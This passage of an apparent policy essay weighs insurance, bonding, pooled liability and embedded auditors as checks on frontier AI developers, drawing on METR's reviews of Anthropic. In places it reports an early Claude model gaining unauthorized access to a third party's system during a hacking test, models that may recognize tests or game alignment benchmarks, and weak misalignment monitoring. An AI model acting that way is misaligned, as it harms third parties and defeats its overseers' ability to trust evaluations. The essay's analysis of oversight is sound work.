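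METR is a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous frontier models are. It has sought donors outside the usual circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore avoids the ordinary conflict of interest over fees. But METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, which no law requires. A company annoyed by a harsh report could refuse access next time, and that might hurt an evaluator as much as losing a fee.

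SaferAI, which grades AI companies on how they manage risk, has a different kind of tie to one of them, Anthropic. According to the article, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early $124 million investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts are some evidence against favoritism, but they are not conclusive, because nobody knows what score a grader without those ties would have given.

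Donated money is not steady either. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies whether safety methods work, reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, against expenses of $2.9 million. It covered the shortfall from its savings. An evaluator in that position might find it hard to turn down a developer's money.

Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president. The article found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grant. But a state that relied on donors would have to trust that such ties did not affect their funding, since nobody requires private donors to avoid conflicts of interest.

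### Pools, lotteries and public auditors

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, this would have come to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

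Even a $10 million contribution would pay for the most demanding kind of audit that anyone could now carry out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) very roughly estimates that a light audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year.

The weak point is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founding members together and supply the first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that gets a bad report can stop paying. If the companies have a strong say in running the fund, assessors no longer have to please any one developer, but they still have to avoid upsetting the developers as a group. That might matter most when an assessor finds that a practice common to the whole industry is unsafe. A compulsory levy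 collected by the government would be harder to escape, and in Gujarat the factories couldn't opt out either.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, with stricter independence rules at each level. At the first, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, and only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also disclose the terms of their engagement, observe a cooling-off period, and avoid depending on one client for their revenue. Only the third and fourth levels require the auditors' funding to come from someone other than the company. The paper considers the third level very difficult to reach today. It recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

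This seems to get the order wrong. The third level is technically difficult because it requires full access to the company's activities and a reliable account of all its computing. Paying auditors from a separate pool needs no new technology, and may even be more valuable at the lower levels, where an auditor who sees only part of the evidence has more room to give the client the benefit of the doubt. A government could introduce pooled payment now and deeper audits when they become possible.

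Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer matters at least as much as pooling the fee. If developers still pick from a list, an auditor paid from the pool has to please them to get work. Random assignment would remove that incentive, and with it the main reason to stay silent about a fault. With only three or four qualified auditors, though, a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again, and it could still reward a friendly one with a consulting contract or a job for its staff. Assignments would also have to match the auditor's expertise, since an auditor that knows computer security may know nothing about biological viruses.

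Back-checks may be easier for some AI tests than for chimneys. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it. The penalty for cheating must be larger when checks are less frequent. Suppose an evaluator gets $1 million for a set of tests and could save $800,000 by inventing most of the results. If a second team repeats one job in five and an evaluator caught cheating loses only the fee, the expected penalty is $200,000, so cheating is profitable. If the evaluator also forfeits a $10 million bond, the expected penalty rises to $2.2 million, and cheating is no longer profitable. Larger bonds can thus partly replace frequent checks, and a state with few skilled staff might prefer to rely on them.

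Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (*Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024) suggest that governments should do the testing themselves for the most dangerous capabilities. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly for critical industries in the United States. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, or a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, for example, officials help design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors do most of the work and officials check the auditors.

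Frontier AI looks more like aviation on nearly all of these counts. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, and that private firms do much of the governance and security work under public supervision. The government would pay for its share from taxes and industry fees, and could appoint private firms from a pool according to their skills. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. The researchers didn't measure how effective the audits were, so their comparison can't show whether governments have divided the work well.

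A public insurer would likewise end the developer's choice, so no developer could shop around for a low estimate of its risk. Trout (2024) proposed an AI Disaster Insurance Program that developers would have to join if their training runs exceeded a certain size, paying a fee for each run. The fee would depend on the risk, and Trout suggested basing it on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. But a fee based on compute alone, like a cyber premium based on revenue, would be the same for careful and careless developers, whereas competing insurers have a reason to tell them apart.

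The FRONTIER Act's ban on pay that depends on the result would still be needed alongside any of these proposals. The ban stops a developer from paying for a particular verdict, while assignment and pooling stop it from rewarding an evaluator for being generally agreeable.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on repaying the surety | Surety has no reason to watch | Repayment through later fees; a weaker incentive for the developer itself | English law; nobody has measured the effect |
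| Random or state assignment | Developer shops for a lenient auditor | Job offers and side contracts; too few evaluators | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Pooled fees | Developer threatens to stop paying | Developers may control the pool together | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Back-checks, with pay or a bond at stake | Auditor skips tests or invents results | Honest disagreements of judgment | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package, with pay at stake |
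| Rotation, cooling-off periods, and bans on shares and consulting | Auditor or its staff grow too close to the client | Loss of experience; few replacements | Andersen shows the danger, not that the cure works |
| Insurer hires the auditor | Auditor answers to the managers it checks | Developer still chooses the insurer; interest stops at the policy limit | Apparently never tried |
| Insurer must keep a large share of the risk | Insurer profits from an underpriced policy | Honest optimism | Untested for frontier AI |
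| Public testing or public insurance | Developer chooses its own guarantor | Political pressure; a shortage of skilled staff | Common in high-risk industries; Stein and colleagues did not measure its effect |

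## What can an outsider see and control inside a frontier developer?

A judge knows at once when a defendant misses a hearing. Anthropic, by contrast, didn't find out until August 2026 that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a third party's computer system in January, during a test of its hacking skills. That delay is longer than the 180 days a California surety has to return a fugitive.

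Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the delay. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In July, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did). The search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering records to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and no other case as bad turned up.

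Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the incident, but the evidence was in a set of records too large for people to read, and an outside insurer could not have found it without help. The wider search also used Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, so a guarantor would need either its own copy of the transcripts or a good reason to trust the reviewer.

Late discovery makes it hard to write the terms of a bond. If a developer must report an incident within 30 days of discovering it, the developer can comply by never searching for incidents. If the 30 days run from the incident, a thorough search can only expose the developer to forfeiture, which gives it a reason not to search.

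Bail avoids this problem because the defendant has to come to the court. A bond could work the same way by requiring the developer to deliver test records, logs and the results of specified searches to an outside checker by a set date, or forfeit money. A missed deadline would then be almost as obvious as a missed hearing. But the checker still couldn't tell from the delivery alone whether the records were complete or the tests were any good.

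### What a guarantor would have to watch

A guarantor would have to look at training first, because a model acquires its dangerous abilities during training, often months before the public hears of the model. It would also have to watch how the company uses its models internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's warning that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. If he is right, a bond that covered only released models would exclude the companies' most powerful ones.

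Security matters because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Incidents show whether the safeguards work. Decisions are the hardest to observe from outside. If a manager overrules a safety team and launches a model, the only traces may be a few messages and the memories of the people involved.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. They would need access to the model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize documents that the company won't hand over.

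The paper also recommends that audit findings expire. A conclusion that is accurate today may mislead people within days or weeks if the developer changes the model, so each finding should list its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails. For the same reason, Weil would have insurers reassess a developer after big changes.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much an auditor takes on trust.

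| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information that the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, the best of current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Full access to the company's activities and a reliable account of its computing | Risks across all relevant systems and procedures | Not yet |
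| 4 | Almost nothing taken on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

These limits affect which promises a surety could sensibly guarantee. An auditor at the first level can confirm that a developer ran a required test on the model it presented, but not that the developer has no other, untested model, because that requires knowing what all the company's computers are doing. A bond written today should therefore mostly cover required actions that a developer can prove it took. A promise never to train a certain kind of model would be very hard to enforce until the higher levels become possible.

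Besides the rules on funding and cooling-off periods, the paper's conditions for independence include standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. A separate body would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the auditors of listed companies. Ball, Weil and Trout contributed to the paper, as did people at METR, Fathom and AIUC, organizations that could gain from a larger role for auditors. Not every contributor endorses all of it.

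### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

Two reviews of Anthropic that METR published in autumn 2026 show how much an outsider can learn about a frontier developer. The October review concerned misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version,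 they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic itself lists some of the gaps, including the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but could do little to check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions.

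In an earlier review, METR had also accepted the company's conclusion while doubting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests of the model.

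METR had access to far more information for its November review. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team saw performance data for unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

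METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz points out that the missing parts include the analysis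 of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With a few exceptions that METR noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because a company can describe the dangers of its agents without helping its rivals much, while evidence about how quickly it is improving its models may show rivals how to do the same.

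### When the experts disagree about a threshold

The November findings were also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects research progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

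In August, Anthropic publicly put its speed-up below two. It was less sure in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, it gave a central estimate just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

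In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current models.

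Crossing a threshold doesn't break a promise, but a bond could require extra safeguards from the day of crossing. The surety's liability would then depend on that date, and well-informed people disagreed about it by months. A court might have to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to two. To avoid this, the bond would have to name the benchmark, the formula and who does the calculation.

For the most serious dangers, nobody could yet write such a clause with much confidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and no settled way exists to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game such benchmarks.

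### What an insurer could have priced

An insurer reading only the public documents could have made a fair start on assessing the smaller risks. It would have known about four cases of unauthorized access, their causes, and roughly how many transcripts Anthropic had searched. From these it could have made a crude estimate of how often such accidents happen, although the number of cases found also depends on how thoroughly a company searches.

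The public versions would have helped much less with a catastrophe policy. METR agreed that the risk was low, but "low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in fifty. On a $2 billion policy, the expected yearly claim would be $2 million in the first case and $40 million in the second. At the 10 percent rate Trout considered, the premium would be $200 million, far above either figure. Most of that premium would cover the insurer's uncertainty about the risk, and a favorable review wouldn't reduce it by much.

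The insurer would also have to guess how long the review would stay accurate. METR thought the risk from misalignment was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but those abilities were growing about twice as fast as before. Across METR's range for this speedup, a one-year policy would cover 13 to 35 months of progress at the old pace. An insurer couldn't narrow that range using the public report, but might have been able to with the redacted analysis of bottlenecks.

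An insurer could refuse to quote a price until the developer showed it the private version, which cyber insurers seldom had the bargaining power to do. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious problem for the mutual insurer that Trout proposes, because its owners would be the competitors from whom Anthropic wants to keep the information. Engineers on loan from one developer could hardly inspect another's training methods. The mutual would need its own permanent staff or an outside evaluator, and its members would have to accept ratings without seeing all the evidence.

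### Withdrawing cover

A guarantor that finds a danger also needs a way to act on it, and an insurer has nothing like a bondsman's power of arrest. It can raise the premium, but the developer can pay more and carry on. It can set a more precise condition, such as requiring the developer to fix a monitoring system before its next training run. However, the usual penalty for breaking a condition is that the insurer refuses to pay claims, which punishes the victims as well as the developer. Where the law forbids developers to operate uninsured, withdrawing cover is the most drastic option.

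A law of that kind would have to set a notice period. With 60 days' notice, the developer has time to fix the fault, appeal or find another insurer, but it may also finish training the model that worried the insurer. Without notice, an insurer's mistake could shut down a service that hospitals and businesses depend on. One compromise would be to halt new training runs and releases immediately but let existing services continue, still insured, until the notice expired.

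Withdrawal can also leave victims uncovered. Many liability policies are "claims-made" and cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network in January, the insurer withdraws in June, and the victim learns of the break-in in August. A claims-made policy would normally pay nothing, but an "occurrence" policy would pay because it covers harm done during its term, whenever the claim arrives. Because AI incidents can come to light this late, the law should require occurrence cover or a long period for reporting claims after a policy ends. It could also make the insurer pay victims even when the developer has broken a condition, then let it recover the money from the developer, much as a surety would.

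Even with good rules, the insurer may be unwilling to withdraw. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, so that stopping it for 60 days costs about $8.2 billion in revenue. A fault adds one percentage point to the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which costs the public an expected $10 billion. Stopping to fix the fault is worthwhile, but an insurer with a $2 billion policy saves only an expected $20 million by insisting on a stop. If the developer offers to double its $200 million premium, both companies do better if the developer keeps operating.

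The insurer could also err in the other direction. If the disaster would do only $20 billion of harm, the expected cost to the public is $200 million, and an $8.2 billion stoppage would cost far more than it saves. The insurer still saves $20 million, because its policy pays out in full either way. It therefore can't judge from its own losses when a shutdown is worth the cost.

Politicians, customers and investors would also press an insurer not to halt one of the country's largest companies, whereas hardly anyone complains when a bondsman surrenders a defendant. It would be better for the insurer to report its reasons to a public official who could order the halt, much as the FRONTIER Act would have IVOs refer imminent dangers to the government. Letting the insurer withdraw cover from a single model or training run would also help, because the insurer would be more willing to impose a smaller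 penalty.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not other developers adopted it.

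According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving this access in October. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

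Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work.

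The point about authority is right, and it undermines the comparison with banks, because a bank can't send a government supervisor home. METR still makes some difference, because even an evaluator with no power to stop anything can make a company look harder at its own records. The fourth hacking incident came to light because Anthropic was collecting records for METR, and METR later said publicly that the company might have crossed its own threshold months earlier. But six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will depend on automated searches and on company staff who tell them where to look. Working beside those staff every day may also make the evaluators reluctant to embarrass them, which is a reason to rotate the team.

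In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed writing the arrangement into law. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei runs a company that the law would bind, so legislators should look closely at the details, especially who would appoint the evaluators and who could redact their reports. But the plan does give evaluators the job of watching developers and the government the job of stopping them, whereas in bail one person both watches the defendant and makes the arrest.

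An insurer could strengthen such a system even before the government had that power, if the law required developers to carry insurance. It could make the evaluators' access a condition of the policy and withdraw cover, after notice, from a developer that refused it. The developer would then have to find another insurer or stop operating.

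## Who could cover a catastrophic loss: insurers, pooled developers or the state

A law that requires developers to be insured protects the public only if the insurer can pay. Bail courts rarely worry about this, because a bail insurer can pay out on a thousand $6,000 bonds and stay in business. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any insurer owns and bring claims on many policies at once.

### Why AI losses strain an insurer

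Insurers can promise far more money than they have because their customers usually have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion sells ten $1 billion policies, each with a 5 percent chance of a full claim this year. If the accidents are unrelated, there is about a 1 percent chance of three or more claims, which would be more than the insurer could pay. If all ten customers depend on the same AI model and would fail together, there is a 5 percent chance that the insurer will owe $10 billion and be able to pay only 20 cents on the dollar. Expected claims are $500 million in both cases, but to pay every claim in full in the second, the insurer would need five times as much capital, which its customers would have to pay for. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, capital limits how much risk insurers can take on, and volatile losses force them to hold more of it.

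The AI market looks more like the second case. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a failure of one of these models with a hurricane. Insurers can measure a storm's strength and estimate the damage from it, but nobody has a similar scale for a faulty model. Insuring more customers doesn't help, because each one that uses the model adds to the same loss.

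Insurers also have few past losses to learn from, and those losses vary too widely for an average to help much in predicting the next claim. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives examples ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over a chatbot's mistake to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

### What insurers will cover in late 2026

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In its September 2026 paper, CSIS cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

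Much of the standard wording comes from Verisk, which writes template policies for American insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes Verisk's three exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording, which excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this means a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff said that AI was involved.

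An insurer with permission to exclude AI might not do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Leung and colleagues, who compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, think insurers are choosing which AI risks to cover rather than abandoning them all. Eight of the products advertise cover for hallucination, in which a model confidently produces something false. The comparison relied on public materials, including marketing, so actual policies may be narrower. Even so, the researchers found no product that covers the combined losses when one model fails many insured companies.

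The available policies are also small. CSIS says that specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Both are well below $500 million, the level above which Trout expects most insurers to refuse cover.

An exclusion at least makes it clear that nobody is standing surety. An old policy that doesn't mention AI may cover AI losses by accident, and Trout and colleagues think that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under such policies. An insurer that doesn't know it has money at stake has no reason to examine its customer's models.

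Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, tells investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning alone proves little. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, the $1.5 billion settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

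Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than six times the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could provide for any one company. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. After a catastrophe, victims might have to compete with the suppliers of that computing power for whatever money was left. To put victims first, a state could make a developer set aside some of its money in advance, much as a defendant deposits cash bail.

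### How reactor owners pay for one another

American utilities had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers refused to cover nuclear plants at any price the utilities could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065.

Each large nuclear plant must now carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, whoever caused it. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum charge to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion, compared with the $13 billion or so that Trout and colleagues give. Owners may owe another 5 percent if legal costs push the total over the limit. They pay in installments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year.

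For example, an accident that did $5 billion of harm would use up the $500 million of insurance and leave $4.5 billion to share, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with twenty reactors would pay nearly $1 billion for another company's accident.

When both layers run out, the owners owe nothing more. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but its contribution has no fixed size. Congress has promised only to review the accident and decide what more to do for the victims. The first two layers could leave most of the cost uncovered. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

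Sharing the bill gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds, and the industry also runs its own peer reviews. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team to each plant about every two years, including engineers on loan from other companies. INPO grades the plant and shows the chief executives how they compare. The grades also affect premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants.

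American reactors became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Peer review probably helped, but federal regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. The figures don't separate the effects of these causes.

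Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), suggests that peer review worked partly because a regulator stood behind it. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that its managers were to blame, and senior executives left. Two sets of inspectors can also miss the same danger. INPO and the regulator both overlooked acid damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that the acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

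A meltdown destroys the owner's plant, which gives reactor owners a further reason to be careful that AI developers mostly lack. A developer whose model helps terrorists still has the model and the data centers. Shared liability alone would therefore probably do less to make AI developers careful than the nuclear record suggests.

### Developers as one another's guarantors

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power plants. CSIS doubts that the nuclear model suits AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors, at known sites and under a single regulator, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that share no regulator.

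This is a good objection to copying the scheme for every business that uses AI. It is weaker if the law makes the developer alone liable for certain catastrophes, as nuclear law does with reactor operators. There are even fewer frontier developers than reactor owners. But a court would still have to establish which model caused the harm, which is harder than identifying which reactor melted down.

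Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that developers guarantee one another. A developer that caused a disaster would pay first, and if the damage bankrupted it, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. Trout and colleagues list this as a possible remedy, partly because it would encourage the industry to police itself.

One advantage of Friedman's rule over the nuclear scheme is that the company at fault would lose everything it had before anyone else paid. Reactor owners start sharing the bill once the first $500 million is spent, so the company at fault pays the public little more than its rivals do.

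Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each must pay up to $10 billion when another can't cover the harm it caused. A $250 million program of inspections and repairs at one company would lower the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point, saving each of the other four an expected $100 million, or $400 million in all. The program is worth buying, but none of the four would buy it alone. They need an organization that makes all of them contribute, and that need is the best argument for combining Friedman's liability with Trout's mutual.

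Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as good regulators involve mutuals. But other scholars had already picked these cases as successes, and nobody seems to have counted the mutuals that monitored their members poorly.

Making members of a group answer for one another is a much older idea than insurance. In medieval England, under a system called frankpledge, most men belonged to a tithing of about ten. If a member fled from a criminal charge, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. Neighbors could easily watch each other because they met every day, and they could afford the fine. AI developers would find it harder to watch each other because they keep their most important work secret, and a catastrophic loss could be too large for them to pay.

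Peers may also prefer to keep a fault quiet. If a fault at one of the five developers adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, it costs each of the others an expected $1 billion, so they have good reason to demand a repair. But if a public report would lead the government to stop all five from releasing models, at a cost of $3 billion each, they would press for the repair in private and tell nobody. INPO has always kept its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold its copies from a public-interest group. Secrecy may make plant managers more candid with inspectors, but the public can't tell whether the peers are acting on what they learn. An AI mutual should at least have to send its findings to the government.

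Members could also use a mutual to keep out competitors. If the law required membership, they could refuse a new developer or charge it too much, and cite safety as the reason. Something similar happened at the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896 and which writes the main American electrical code. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this campaign.

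Antitrust law could also hinder an honest mutual. Competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products, and if the mutual barred members from releasing a model until its inspectors approved it, a court might treat that rule as such an agreement. A federal statute exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. Congress would probably have to authorize the mutual explicitly, and could put a public official in charge of admissions and appeals.

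The hardest problem for a pool is that it would have so few members. Suppose one of five developers causes $500 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. The other four would owe $100 billion each, which might bankrupt them too, and a government would hesitate to enforce a bill that closed every leading AI company in the country. Capping each developer's contribution at $10 billion would avoid this but raise only $40 billion, a tenth of the shortfall.

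The bill would also come at a bad time. After Fukushima, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, so a charge on other owners would have fallen on companies whose plants were earning nothing. An AI disaster might likewise frighten customers and investors away from every developer at once. A pool of developers could probably inspect its members well and pay for a medium-sized disaster, but it couldn't be relied on for the largest ones.

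### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds draw on capital from investors around the world, who have far more of it than the insurance industry. An insurer can back ten $1 billion policies with $2 billion of capital, but a $1 billion catastrophe bond requires the whole $1 billion to be in an account from the start, which makes the cover expensive. Trout and colleagues estimate that these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber market.

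The bonds also need a trigger that investors can check. Leung and colleagues suggest a long outage, the withdrawal of a model, or insurance claims above a set total, but point out that each might miss the real loss. For example, a model could help someone release a virus without going offline, and a bond triggered by an outage would pay nothing. The developer also decides whether to withdraw a model, so it might do so too readily if the money went to its insurer, or leave a dangerous model running if a payout made the next bond more expensive.

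Investors in catastrophe bonds seldom inspect anything themselves. The return they demand could still be informative, since a rise would show that they had become more worried. But they know much less about the risk than the developer does, and Trout and colleagues expect somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing it before a bond could be sold. Catastrophe bonds would therefore be a useful source of money for an insurer or mutual that already inspects developers, but they would be a poor substitute for that insurer or mutual.

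### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

No insurer, pool or investor could compensate people for a disaster that destroyed the economy. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes a public insurance program that would charge developers for the risk before each very large training run. If a run had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, for example, the fee would be $1 billion.

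The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It might ask how likely a particular disaster is within a given period if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing power. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum is meant to keep the answers honest. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will respond. Experts earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

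In the original version of the method, part of the score for an answer is

log(share who gave it ÷ share the group predicted)

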